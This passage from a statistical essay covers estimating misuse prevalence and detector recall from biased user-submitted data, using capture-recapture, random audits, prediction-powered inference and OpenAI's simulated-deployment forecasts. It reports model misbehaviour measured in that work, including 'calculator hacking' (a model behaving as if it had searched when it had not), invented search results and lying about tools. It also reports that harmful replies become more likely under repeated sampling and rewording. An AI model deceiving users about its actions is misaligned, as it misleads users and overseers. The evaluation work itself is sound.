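When φ is 0, submission is ignorable because it depends on the proxy but not on the label, and the factor is ρ. When φ is 1, submission depends on the underlying tendency but not on the proxy, and the factor is 1/ρ. The data contain no information about φ, so Andridge suggests reporting results for 0, 0.5 and 1. The factor ranges only from 0.8 to 1.25 if ρ is 0.8, but from 0.17 to 5.9 if ρ is 0.17.

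Andridge tested the index on a US family survey of 19,800 people, treating the 15,923 smartphone users as the selected sample. The true bias in the share of men who had never married was −1.1 percentage points. Manski's bounds ran from −9.4 to 11.8 points, while the index gave a much narrower range because the features predicted marriage well (ρ was 0.82). For low income among women, ρ was only 0.17, and one end of the index's range equaled a Manski bound.

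West and Andridge's *Evaluating Pre-election Polling Estimates Using a New Measure of Non-ignorable Selection Bias* (2023) gave the index a harder test, using seven state polls from the 2020 US presidential election with response rates of 4.5% to 6.5%. The index detected that the polls in Minnesota and Wisconsin understated support for Donald Trump, but it missed a similar bias in Pennsylvania. Estimates adjusted with the index were often closer to the election result than the polls' own weighted estimates. However, the data on likely voters came from a survey that was not available before the election, so pollsters could not have made the same corrections at the time.

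These polls had strong predictors, such as party identification, and an outcome near 50%, but misuse feeds often have neither. With language as the only feature in the running example, the index gives a prevalence of 16.4% when φ is 0 and about 12% when φ is 1, so its range excludes the true 2%. The index assumes that the underlying tendency follows a bell curve among both submitted and unsubmitted items. That assumption fails when misuse is rare and users are ten times as likely to submit it as other items. For a feed like this one, setting limits on the selection ratio directly is safer.

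### Estimating unseen misuse from two feeds

*Capture-recapture* estimates the size of a population from the overlap between incomplete lists. Ecologists use it to count animals, and *Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* (2026) applies it to deaths in the Gaza conflict. If two lists are independent and every item has the same chance of appearing on a given list, the expected overlap is the population size times the two chances. Rearranging gives

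estimated total = (items on list 1 × items on list 2) / items on both lists

Suppose a second feed independently receives misuse at the same rates as the first. Each feed holds 2,000 misuse items. They share 10,000 × 0.16 × 0.16 = 256 conspicuous items and 10,000 × 0.04 × 0.04 = 16 subtle ones, or 272 in all. The formula gives 2,000 × 2,000 / 272, or about 14,700 misuse items, but there are 20,000.

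The estimate is too low because both feeds favour conspicuous items. An item in one feed has a 13.6% chance of being in the other, compared with 10% for misuse items overall. The large overlap makes the feeds look more complete than they are. If labellers could separate conspicuous items from inconspicuous ones, the formula would give the correct 10,000 for each kind.

Anne Chao's estimator treats such a result as a lower bound. Let f₁ be the number of misuse items found in exactly one feed, f₂ the number found in both, and f₀ the unknown number found in neither. If each item has the same chance p in both feeds, though p may differ between items, the expected counts are

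f₀ = sum of (1 − p)²

f₁ = sum of 2p(1 − p)

f₂ = sum of p²

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the square of the sum of p(1 − p) can't exceed the sum of p² times the sum of (1 − p)². Therefore

f₀ ≥ f₁² / (4 × f₂)

Here f₁ is 3,456 and f₂ is 272, so at least 10,978 misuse items are in neither feed. Adding the 3,728 items in at least one feed again gives a total of about 14,700. Apart from chance error, prevalence is therefore at least 1.5%, a far more useful minimum than 0.2%.

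This bound fails if the feeds favour opposite kinds of misuse. If users of the second feed submitted 4% of conspicuous and 16% of subtle items, the overlap would be only 128 and the simple formula would give 31,250. The estimate is also inflated if the evaluator fails to recognise that two records describe the same item. Missing half of the 272 matches would raise it to 29,400. Different news reports of one incident are harder to match than identical files, which share a fingerprint.

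Copying between feeds has the opposite effect, because it increases the overlap. *On the estimation of population size from a post-stratified two sample capture-recapture* (2017) notes that this kind of positive dependence is common in public health data and leads to underestimates. According to *On the Estimation of Population Size from a Dependent Triple Record System* (2019), uneven chances of inclusion do not bias the estimate if they affect only one of two independent lists. For example, a second collection that held 10% of both conspicuous and subtle misuse would share 200 items with the original feed, and the formula would give the true total of 20,000.

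More feeds allow more complex models, but Johndrow, Lum and Manrique-Vallier (2016), in *Estimating the observable population size from biased samples*, cite earlier work suggesting that nobody can reliably estimate the total when the chance of capture varies between items. They propose estimating only the number of items whose chance exceeds some threshold. In the running example, with a threshold of 10%, the estimate would include the 10,000 conspicuous items and leave out the subtle ones.

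### Applying these methods to AI incidents

*Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) proposes applying Manski's bounds to AI incident databases to examine whether failures lead to harm more often in highly automated systems, and whether selective reporting could explain such a pattern. The bounds widen as the share of unreported incidents grows. Srivastava and Sah do not calculate any bounds and leave the empirical work for later.

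They also suggest reporting an *E-value*, the minimum strength of association that an unmeasured common cause would need with both automation and harm to fully explain the pattern. For a risk ratio of 3, the E-value is 3 + √(3 × 2), or about 5.4. Because the E-value addresses confounding rather than missing reports, a simple tipping point would address reporting more directly by showing how much reporting rates would have to differ to explain the pattern. If harm looked three times as common in highly automated systems, a threefold difference would be enough.

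Prevalence is harder to bound, because an incident database has no count of all AI uses and almost no records of harmless ones. Srivastava and Sah list that count among the data their method needs. Capture-recapture doesn't need it, because it estimates the total number of incidents from the overlap between two lists. The AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor are natural candidates for those lists. Both rely on the news, so they would probably overlap more than independent lists, making the estimate too low. The monitor's repeated entries for the same incident could make it too high, so the evaluator would have to merge them before treating the result as a minimum.

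### Whether wide ranges are useful

Whether a worst-case range is too wide depends on the decision. Manski recounts that the statistician William Cochran helped propose a worst-case calculation for surveys in 1954 but later judged the resulting values too large to be useful. Manski and Molinari could say little about how many Italians had been infected by 6 April 2020, yet their bounds put the death rate among the infected at no more than 8.6%, compared with 12.5% among confirmed cases. By late April, Stoye's bounds for Italy also ruled out the idea that the virus was only about as deadly as flu.

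In the running example, suppose a platform will delete flagged items automatically only if the detector's precision is at least 95%. Precision in the feed is 94.5%. If users are at least as likely to submit flagged misuse as flagged benign items, precision in the population can't be higher, so the platform shouldn't delete automatically. Whether most flags are correct remains uncertain, because precision could be anywhere from 36% to 85% if the selection ratio among flagged items is between 3 and 30.

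When the best option depends on where the true prevalence falls within the range, Manski recommends *minimax regret*, which means choosing the option whose largest possible shortfall from the best choice in hindsight is smallest. Suppose a review programme costs $300,000 and prevents $10 of harm for each misuse item on the platform. With prevalence between 0.7% and 6.4%, it would prevent between $68,000 and $637,000 of harm. Running the programme could lose up to $232,000, while rejecting it could forgo a net benefit of up to $337,000, so running it is the minimax-regret choice.

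If costs and benefits scale with the share of the platform covered, covering 59% of it reduces the largest possible regret to about $138,000. The rule doesn't guarantee the right choice. At the true prevalence of 2%, the full programme would lose $100,000 and the partial one $59,000. The $138,000 is also the most the platform could gain by learning the true prevalence before choosing, so it should pay no more than that for a random sample to inform this decision.

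## Drawing and labelling a random audit sample

An evaluator who labels a random sample of the unsubmitted items can measure what the earlier methods had to assume. The evaluator sets the sampling probabilities, so they are known exactly, and the result holds regardless of why people submitted the other items. The evaluator needs access to the unsubmitted items, and the labels must be mostly correct.

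### Double sampling

Survey researchers first faced this problem with people who ignored questionnaires. Hansen and Hurwitz (2004), in *The Problem of Nonresponse in Sample Surveys*, an excerpt reprinted from their 1946 paper, recommend *double sampling*. Thompson, Kaputa and Bechtel (2018), in *Strategies for subsampling nonrespondents for economic programs*, describe the original procedure, in which researchers mail a cheap questionnaire to everyone in the sample, then send interviewers to a random subset of those who don't reply. The interviewed subset represents everyone who didn't reply by mail, while those who did represent only themselves.

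For a feed of N items' worth of population, the same idea gives

prevalence = (misuse in the feed + unsubmitted items × share of misuse in the audit sample) / N

In the running example, 18,000 of the 988,200 unsubmitted items are misuse, so a random sample of 5,000 contains about 91. The estimate is

(2,000 + 988,200 × 91/5,000) / 1,000,000 = 2.0%

with a 95% margin of error of about 0.4 percentage points. Assuming a selection ratio between 3 and 30 gave a range of 0.7% to 6.4%. The audit gives 1.6% to 2.4% and also estimates the ratio itself, at between about 8 and 12.

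Almost all of this information comes from the audit. The feed holds only a tenth of the misuse, so ignoring it and drawing a random sample of 5,000 items from the whole population would give nearly the same margin of error.

The audit also corrects the recall estimate. The detector flags about 60 of the 91 misuse items in the sample. Scaling up these counts and adding the 1,680 flagged misuse items from the feed gives a recall of about 68%. The margin of error is 9 points, which is wide but still excludes the 84% recall measured on the feed.

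*Double Sample to Minimize Bias Due to Non-response in a Mail Survey* (Smith, 2009) describes a double sample of nurses in California and Pennsylvania. About 53,000 of roughly 165,000 nurses replied by mail. The researchers then drew a sample of 1,300 who hadn't replied, offered them money and a shorter questionnaire, and got answers from 91%. In California, 6.0% of the mail respondents were men, compared with 10.6% of the second sample, and the combined estimate was 9.4%. The mail survey's total error on this question was more than three times that of the double sample.

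On other questions, the second sample made the estimates worse. Nurses who had replied to the mail survey gave their hospitals the same ratings as nurses who hadn't, so there was no bias to remove, and the combined estimate had more than four times the error of the mail survey alone. Smith points out that nobody could have known this without drawing the second sample.

Thompson and colleagues point out that if someone outside the follow-up sample replies late, an unbiased estimate has to leave that reply out, because the follow-up sample already represents that person. Survey managers hate to discard data and usually keep it, which introduces some bias. Users will likewise keep submitting items after an evaluator has drawn the audit sample, so the evaluator should fix the set of submissions on the day of the draw and count anything that arrives later as unsubmitted.

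### Sampling likely misuse more often

Labelling 5,000 items to find 91 cases is expensive. An evaluator can find more by sampling suspicious items at a higher rate, then weighting each item by the inverse of its known probability. Suppose the evaluator in the running example splits the same 5,000 labels according to the detector's flag:

| Unsubmitted items | Number | Labelled | Misuse found | Items each label represents |
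|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 21,522 | 1,000 | 549 | 21.5 |
| Not flagged | 966,678 | 4,000 | 26 | 242 |

Adding the feed's 2,000 to the weighted total again gives a prevalence of 2.0%, and the margin of error falls from 0.37 points to 0.25. A poor detector would make the sampling less efficient but would not bias the estimate, since it only influences which items people look at.

The margin of error for recall falls only from 9 points to 8. Recall depends on how much misuse the detector misses, and the evaluator has found only 26 such cases. Oversampling what a detector flags adds little information about the misuse it misses, so an audit of recall needs some other signal of risk.

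Wei and colleagues used a separate classifier for this purpose. They sorted visible Reddit comments into eight equal-sized groups by the classifier's score for personal attacks and labelled 50 from each as a pilot. The pilot shows how to divide the remaining labels, since the most efficient share for a group is proportional to

number of items in the group × √(p × (1 − p))

where p is the group's share of misuse. In six communities, this design needed 15% to 42% fewer labels than simple random sampling, even though the classifier had learned from a different community.

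An auditor can also give each item its own sampling probability, which statisticians call importance sampling. *Needle in a Haystack* (2020), on evaluating classifiers when positive cases are extremely rare, describes it as generally better than grouping items at reducing random error.

### Pinterest's daily measurements

Pinterest samples this way every day. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe a system that had run for more than a year across several policy areas. It measures the share of views that went to violating content:

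prevalence = views of violating items / views of all items

A violating image that nobody saw that day therefore counts for nothing, and one with a million views counts a million times.

Each item gets a sampling weight based on its views and on a risk score from the company's safety models:

weight = views^ν × (score^γ + ε)

The chance of picking an item on any one draw is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. The exponents ν and γ control how strongly views and risk affect the draw, and Pinterest sets both to 1. The small constant ε is a floor that keeps every viewed item eligible. Without it, an item with a score of zero could never enter the sample, and no reweighting could correct for that. New items without a score get a stand-in value, such as the day's median.

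The estimate divides each sampled item's views by its draw probability p:

estimated prevalence = (sum of views/p over violating items in the sample) / (sum of views/p over all items in the sample)

When both exponents are 1, the view counts cancel and each sampled item's weight is proportional to 1/(score + ε). An item with a score of 0.8 is about eight times as likely to be picked as an equally viewed item with a score of 0.1, and it gets about an eighth of the weight.

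In production, adding the risk score raised the share of violating items in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11, depending on the policy. Dobi and colleagues also tested different values of γ in a simulation of 300,000 items, 0.5% of which were violations. Raising γ from 0 to 1 narrowed the confidence interval by 46%. Raising it to 4 made a fifth of the sample violations, but the interval was 2.9 times as wide as at γ = 1 because a few low-scoring items with huge weights dominated the result. At γ = 4, the effective sample size was about 1% of the actual one.

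Making the simulated risk score much less accurate widened the estimate's interval by 63%, though the estimate stayed within 0.3% of the truth. This matters for subtle misuse, which a risk model may score as harmless. The floor keeps such items in the sampling frame and the estimate unbiased, but the system will rarely draw them, and each one it draws will move the estimate a lot.

Pinterest uses a language model to label 10,000 to 100,000 items a day for each policy, because people would be too slow. Policy experts review the model's prompt. Before launching a measurement, Pinterest compares the model's labels with the majority vote of three human reviewers. After launch, it keeps checking the labels by sending a random part of the daily sample to people.

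Dobi and colleagues also report that prevalence "correlates weakly with confirmed user reports". They note that many harms go unreported, partly because some users don't report content they were looking for. Mistaken complaints don't explain the mismatch, because Pinterest had confirmed the reports. The company publishes neither the correlation nor the prevalence figures, so outsiders can't judge how large the mismatch is. Part of the mismatch may also come from comparing a count of reports with a share of views. Even so, Pinterest has both measures and found that it could not use one in place of the other.

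### False positives when misuse is rare

A random sample removes selection bias but not labelling errors. A labeller's false positives inflate measured prevalence, just as a detector's false alarms inflate the share of items it flags. A labeller with 90% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate would measure a true prevalence of 2% as 1.9%, which is close enough for most purposes. It would measure a true prevalence of 0.1% as 0.19%, nearly double, because more than half of the items it marks as violations would be harmless. Missed violations lower this labeller's estimate by a tenth of the true prevalence, however rare misuse is, but the relative error from false positives grows without limit as misuse becomes rarer. Pinterest therefore tunes its prompts mainly to avoid false positives.

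The Rogan–Gladen formula can correct the estimate if the evaluator knows the false positive and false negative rates. Pinterest applies it when the false positive rate reaches about a tenth of measured prevalence, or when the gap between the model's results and human ones approaches the smallest change the measurement is meant to detect. However, estimating a false positive rate as low as 0.1% to within a fifth of its value would take about 96,000 harmless items with trusted labels.

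Those items must also come from the same kind of random draw. If risky or widely viewed content is harder to label, error rates measured on a convenient set of examples will be wrong for the whole sample. Pinterest estimates its error rates from a random subset of the daily sample, weighted in the same way.

Human reviewers make mistakes too. When Pinterest scored reviewers against expert labels, the majority vote of three people had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, about 3 points higher than a single reviewer's. A majority vote of three language models scored within 2 points of the single reviewer.

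### Combining machine labels with a few human ones

*Prediction-powered inference* corrects the machine's labels without estimating its error rates separately. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, take the machine's average over a large sample and subtract its average error, measured on a small random sample that people have also labelled:

estimate = average machine label in the large sample − average of (machine label − human label) in the small sample

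*PPI is the Difference Estimator* (2026) points out that survey statisticians have long known this as the difference estimator. It has the same structure as the doubly robust estimate described earlier, except that the labelled items are a random sample and need no estimated weights.

Suppose a machine with a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1% labels all million items in the running example. It marks 2.78% as misuse. People then label 5,000 random items, which by chance include 115 misuse items instead of the expected 100. These labels alone give a prevalence of 2.3%. The machine marks 153 of the same 5,000 items, or 3.06%, so it appears to overstate prevalence by 0.76 percentage points. Subtracting this from 2.78% gives 2.02%. The extra misuse items in the sample raised both the human and machine figures, so most of their effect cancelled out.

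Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on datasets where they knew every true label. To show that more than 20% of galaxies in a survey have spiral arms, they needed 189 human labels with the machine's predictions and 449 without them. The reduction was smaller in a study of gene expression, where they needed 764 labels instead of 900.

A bad machine can make the estimate less precise than human labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this with a number λ that controls how much the machine counts:

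estimate = λ × average machine label + average of (human label − λ × machine label)

The estimate is unbiased for any λ fixed in advance, as *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes, even if the machine is biased. Setting λ to 1 gives the original method, and setting it to 0 ignores the machine. In practice, software picks the value that minimises the estimated error. For the running example, with 5,000 human labels and a machine that has a recall of 90%, the 95% margins of error in percentage points are:

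| Machine's false positive rate | Human labels only | Original method | With the best λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 1% | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| 5% | 0.39 | 0.61 | 0.34 |

If 2% of items are misuse and a classifier wrongly flags 5% of harmless items as misuse, most of the items it flags are harmless. In that case, using the original method would be worse than not using it.

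Evaluators can reduce the number of human labels they need further by sending people more of the items on which the machine is least certain. *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Brawand, Peterson and colleagues, 2026) does this with several machines of different cost and accuracy. The estimate stays unbiased because evaluators still select items for human labelling at random, with known probabilities that the analysis corrects for.

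The human-labelled items must not also be used to train the machine labeller or tune its prompt. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) tested this on housing data, with 1,000 records for training and a separate 1,000 for the estimate. When the model was trained on both sets, nominal 90% intervals for three of the four quantities contained the true value only about half the time. The model was more accurate on the records it had trained on than on others, so the correction for its errors was too small.

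### When the trusted labels come from submissions

The feed's existing human labels are not a substitute for the random sample when calculating the correction. In the running example, the machine would mark 1,800 of the 2,000 submitted misuse items and 98 of the 9,800 benign ones, or 16.1% of the feed. The true share is 16.9%, so the machine seems to understate prevalence by 0.9 points. Adding this to 2.78% gives 3.6%.

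The machine's labels overstate prevalence in the population, because harmless items, and hence false alarms, are far more common there than in the feed. The correction moves the estimate in the wrong direction and leaves it further from 2% than the uncorrected labels would.

Song and colleagues found the same weakness in an experiment where they made homes above a certain price 2, 5 or 10 times as likely to have a label. They then estimated how price related to income and other factors. All the prediction-powered methods they tried gave biased results, as did using the labelled homes alone, and the bias generally grew as the selection got stronger. More accurate predictions reduce random error, but the correction is valid only if the labelled items represent the rest.

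### How many labels an audit needs

For prevalence, the number of random items to label is roughly

(1.96 / relative error)² × (1 − prevalence) / prevalence

Wei and colleagues calculate that estimating prevalence to within a fifth of its value takes about 1,500 labels when prevalence is 5.9%, 9,500 when it is 1%, and 96,000 when it is 0.1%. Halving that margin of error takes four times as many labels.

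Recall needs its own calculation, because only misuse items contribute to it:

misuse items needed = 1.96² × recall × (1 − recall) / (margin of error)²

The evaluator then divides the number of misuse items needed by the share of sampled items that are misuse of the relevant kind. The audit of 5,000 in the running example was large enough for prevalence, but only about 49 of its 91 misuse items were subtle, so it would measure the detector's 40% recall on subtle misuse with a margin of error of 14 points. A margin of 10 points requires 92 subtle items, which means labelling about 9,500 items, because subtle misuse makes up just under 1% of the unsubmitted items. A margin of 5 points requires labelling 38,000. An evaluator who can't guess the recall beforehand should plan for 50%, which requires the most items.

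A second detector can reduce the number of labels needed. The one from the earlier comparison catches 70% of subtle misuse. If the two detectors make their mistakes independently within each kind of item, the second flags about 14,000 unsubmitted items that the first does not, and 29% of these are subtle misuse. By sampling this group heavily, along with the items the first detector flags, the evaluator can get the 10-point margin with about 2,300 labels instead of 9,500.

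About 1,600 of those labels must go to the 950,000 items that neither detector flags. The evaluator would expect to find only about three subtle cases among them. Each case would represent roughly 600 items, so finding one more would lower estimated recall by about 2 points. With so few cases, the usual margin of error is only approximate, and a cautious evaluator would label more of this group.

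Choosing between two detectors takes far fewer labels than measuring either one's recall. Misuse that both catch or both miss doesn't affect which has the higher recall, so the evaluator only has to label items on which they disagree. If the evaluator labelled 500 of the unsubmitted items that only the first detector flags and 500 of those that only the second flags, then added the feed's results, they would find that the second catches about 1,500 more misuse items, give or take 700. Using the feed's 11,800 labels alone, the evaluator had wrongly ranked the first detector higher.

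### What to do when a full audit isn't possible

Outside researchers usually can't draw items from a platform's servers. Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues observe in *Foundation Model Transparency Reports* (2024) that social media companies rarely give outsiders enough access to verify their published figures, although the EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to share data with researchers. A platform could also run the audit itself and let an outside auditor draw the random numbers and relabel some of the items.

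Outsiders can draw the sample themselves when content is public. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities*, Park, Seering and Bernstein (2022) studied comments in 97 popular Reddit communities. Classifiers flagged possible violations of widely shared rules, such as those against personal attacks and bigotry, and people checked a sample of the flagged comments. Moderators had removed about 1 in 20 violations in 2016 and 1 in 10 in 2020.

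The classifiers had a recall of 99%, but Park and colleagues trained and tested them on comments that moderators had removed. The classifiers may also have missed the kinds of violations that moderators tend to overlook, in which case the true removal rates were even lower. Labelling a random sample of the comments that the classifiers did not flag would test this.

A company may be able to sample private messages under strict access rules, but it can't read end-to-end encrypted ones. Asking users to volunteer their messages reintroduces the selection bias of user-submitted data. The evaluator can instead restrict the target population to readable content, or calculate bounds on prevalence across all content. If a tenth of all items are unreadable and prevalence is 2% among the others, overall prevalence lies between 1.8% and 11.8%.

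Suppose that, besides the 91 clear cases, labellers can't decide about 50 of the 5,000 audited items. Dropping those 50 would assume that misuse is as common among them as among the rest, which is unlikely for items that are hard to judge. Counting them first as benign and then as misuse gives a prevalence between 2.0% and 3.0%, so undecided items can matter more than sampling error even when they make up only 1% of the sample. The evaluator can use double sampling here too, by picking a random half of the 50 and investigating them thoroughly, for example by tracing a recording to its source.

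Misuse can be too rare to measure with a random sample of practical size. If 1 item in 100,000 is misuse, estimating prevalence to within a fifth of its true value would take 9.6 million random labels. For rarer violations, Pinterest labels more items, adjusts the sampling weights and pools a week's results. Pooling narrows the margin of error by a factor of about 2.6. Risk scores help most when they detect the type of misuse being measured, and they may fail on a new type.

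A random sample that contains no misuse still sets an upper limit on prevalence, which is about 3/n with 95% confidence for a sample of n items. For 5,000 items, the limit is about 0.06%. On a platform with a million items, that would still allow for up to about 600 cases.

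## Checking whether the set predicts what happens in use

An evaluator can test any set by writing down what it predicts and comparing that with a random sample of later use. For the detector in the running example, the first comparison needs no labels. The detector flags 15% of the feed, so an operator who assumed the feed was representative would expect it to flag 15% of all items, but it flags 2.33%.

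Labeling a small random sample of the detector's flags from actual use is enough to check its precision, because the sample would contain far more false alarms than the user-submitted data predicts.

A forecast can pass this check and still be wrong about recall. The Rogan–Gladen estimate combined a prevalence of 1.6% with the feed's recall of 84% and gave a precision of 58%, which is correct. Labelling flagged items would confirm the precision but would not reveal the error in recall, because the misuse that a detector misses is never flagged. Checking recall requires labelling unflagged items too.

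### OpenAI's simulated deployments

For a set of prompts, the thing to predict is how often a model will respond badly once people are using it. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, made such forecasts for new models in ChatGPT. Their method has four steps:

1. Draw a uniform random sample of users' messages from recent traffic, each with the conversation that led up to it.
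2. Remove the old model's reply and have the new model write one.
3. Have another language model label the new replies for each kind of misbehaviour. The share it labels is the forecast.
4. After release, label a sample of real traffic in the same way and compare.

The researchers used about 1.3 million conversations from the deployments of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 between August 2025 and March 2026. They tracked 20 categories. Eleven concern disallowed content, such as help with violent crime, and nine concern signs of misalignment, such as inventing search results.

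The rates cover both misuse, such as a user getting the model's help with a crime, and misbehavior that involves no misuse, such as the model lying about its tools. They also combine how often people make harmful requests with how often the model complies, so they don't show how many harmful requests the model refused.

For GPT-5.4, the team registered forecasts before the release in March 2026. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The forecasts for the earlier models were retrospective.

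### Three sources of prompts

OpenAI's usual safety tests use "challenging prompts", real conversations chosen because they had previously led a model to misbehave. Williams and colleagues compared these with the random sample across nine categories of disallowed content and three changes of model. For each of the 27 combinations, they checked whether the challenging prompts had correctly predicted a rise or fall in misbehaviour.

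| Source of prompts | Rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more | Smaller changes |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample of past traffic | 12 of 13 correct (92%) | 8 of 14 correct |
| Challenging prompts | 7 of 13 correct (54%) | 9 of 14 correct |

The random sample predicted the larger changes much better than the challenging prompts did, but neither source did much better than guessing on the smaller ones. Three of the challenging prompts' six misses were on extremism, where no model failed any of the prompts, so the set predicted no change. Without those three cases, the random sample got 9 of 10 right and the challenging prompts got 7. Only four of the 13 larger changes come from GPT-5.4, the one model with blinded forecasts. The random sample got all four right and the challenging prompts got two.

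The third source was WildChat, whose users volunteered their conversations. The researchers had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 write new final replies to 100,000 of them. They measured error by dividing the larger of the predicted and actual rates by the smaller, so predicting half or double the actual rate counts as an error of 2. The average error was 2.44 for WildChat and 1.75 for recent traffic. Predictions from WildChat were also right about which of two models was better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

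WildChat's disadvantage can't all be attributed to volunteering, because its conversations date from 2023 and 2024 and people now use chatbots differently. Separating the two causes would require a random sample of ChatGPT traffic from the same years, which the study didn't include.

*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the comparison to five models. WildChat's forecast was within a factor of about 11 of the real rate in 95% of cases. The six categories most connected with agentic work, in which a model uses tools over many steps, had errors about 37 times as large as those in the other categories. Weighting could do little to reduce these errors, because WildChat has few agentic conversations to weight more heavily. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages.

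### Where the forecasts failed

The simplest forecast is that every rate will stay as it was under the previous model. For GPT-5.4, the simulation did not beat this overall. The researchers scored each forecast by

−[K × ln p + (N − K) × ln(1 − p)] / N

where p is the predicted rate and K is the number of replies, out of N, that showed the misbehaviour. Lower scores are better. The simulation scored better than the no-change forecast on 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66).

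Common categories dominate this average. For fabricated facts, the simulation predicted 127 cases per 100,000 replies, the previous model's rate was 268, and the true rate was 322. Without that category, the simulation would have scored better overall than the previous model's rates. The simulation scored better on seven of the 11 categories of disallowed content, which are closer to misuse, and the two methods' totals across all 11 were almost equal.

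The simulation had a smaller error than a no-change forecast in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Looking only at these categories favours the simulation, because a no-change forecast must be wrong by at least that factor in each of them, and nobody knows before a release which rates will change.

The simulation's worst prediction was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted a fall from 11 to 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, or 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues accept that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

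To find the cause of such errors, the researchers also had GPT-5.4 write new replies to its own users' conversations. If the rate of misbehavior in these replies differs from the rate in the real ones, the simulated environment must be the cause, because the prompts are the same. Comparing these replies with GPT-5.4's replies to the older GPT-5.2 conversations isolates the effect of the prompts. Most of the largest errors came from the environment. If the simulated environment had been perfect, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main problem was that they generated replies through different software from the live product, and they have since corrected this.

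Both sets of conversations were random samples from the same product, taken a few months apart. A feed of user submissions can differ from ordinary traffic far more than these two samples differed from each other, so the choice of prompts may still matter.

The study also excluded conversations from people who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve models, temporary chats, business accounts, API traffic, the coding agent Codex, and any conversation with an attached file. The researchers applied the same exclusions to the outcomes, so the forecasts could match them perfectly and still be wrong about the missing traffic. Someone planning misuse might well prefer a temporary chat. Any harm the graders overlook is also missing from both the forecast and the outcome.

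OpenAI later used the method on coding agents. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a simulation of 54,218 tasks from the company's own staff produced 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 for the previous model. OpenAI treats this mainly as evidence about internal use, because outside customers use the model differently.

### What a representative sample misses

A simulated deployment, like a random audit sample, will usually miss very rare failures. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) says the method can't be expected to measure behaviours rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. A harm occurring at that rate could appear 5,000 times a day on a service that handled a billion messages daily.

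Williams and colleagues calculated that their audit of GPT-5.4, which used about 700,000 conversations, would find any new kind of misbehaviour more common than about 0.003%. They found nothing new above that threshold. The calculation assumes that the audit detects every kind of misbehaviour that appears at least ten times. The evidence for this is weak, because although the audit found calculator hacking in a retrospective test, that was only one, fairly common behaviour.

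Even a representative set of prompts reveals little about what a persistent user can get from a model. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a prompt that is refused once may get a harmful answer on a later attempt. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests from a public benchmark to five small open models. When they took only the most likely reply, Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When they randomly sampled 10,000 replies to each request, it answered 74% of them harmfully at least once. For the safest of the five models, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

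Taking one random reply per prompt doesn't bias the average rate. If every prompt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a harmful reply, 100,000 random prompts will produce about ten. But someone who tries the same prompt 10,000 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one harmful reply. People who misuse a model deliberately have more reason to keep trying than ordinary users do.

Generating 10,000 replies to every prompt is expensive, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling. They altered each model to make harmful replies more common, sampled from the altered version, and gave each reply the weight

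probability of the reply under the original model / probability under the altered model

This method uses the same reasoning as inverse-probability weighting, except that the researchers can calculate the probabilities exactly instead of estimating them. It matched the results of brute-force sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer replies. About 500 replies were enough to estimate a risk of around 1 in 10,000.

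Another model also reworded each request 25 times without trying to evade the safeguards. Rewording could change the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. A set with only one wording of each request can therefore give a badly wrong estimate of the risk, even if it covers the right subjects in the right proportions.

To predict the worst case among n future prompts, they used the formula

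P(at least one prompt has a risk above τ) = 1 − P(a prompt's risk is at most τ)ⁿ

If 1 prompt in 1,000 is above the threshold τ, 500 future prompts have a 39% chance of including at least one that is. Forecasts based on 30% of the reworded prompts worked well for the other 70%, but this was an easy test, because a random split puts different wordings of the same request in both parts. The formula depends on the evaluated prompts resembling future ones, which a feed of user submissions can't guarantee. The method also requires access to the model's internals, and Angell and colleagues tested it only on single questions to models that don't reason before answering.

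### The case for stress tests

For rare and serious harms, a deliberately unrepresentative set is often the only practical choice. Evaluators can have experts write 1,000 requests for help with a violent attack, or take them from user reports, without searching through millions of random messages. A model that answers 50 of the 1,000 requests has a weakness worth fixing, however rare such requests are. The set can't show how often such answers will occur in use, which is why OpenAI presents deployment simulation as a complement to stress tests.

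A combined approach is to sample real traffic by risk score, as Pinterest does, and then correct for the unequal sampling probabilities. Williams and colleagues suggest this for rare failures. This approach can't reveal a danger that appears only when a new model gives people abilities they have never tried to use.

In the GPT-6 Astra system card, OpenAI also applies its warning about its mental health tests to a set of ChatGPT conversations in which users had reported a factual mistake. It expects much higher error rates on this set than in ordinary use, but the set can still show whether a new model repeats the mistakes users noticed.

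Stress tests can also distort comparisons between models. OpenAI built one set from attacks designed to defeat its earlier models and notes that those models score worse on it. Suppose two models each fail on 10% of prompts, independently of each other. On a set of the older model's failures, the older model fails every time and the newer one fails 10% of the time, although they are equally safe. For a fairer comparison, evaluators would choose prompts without regard to either model's results.

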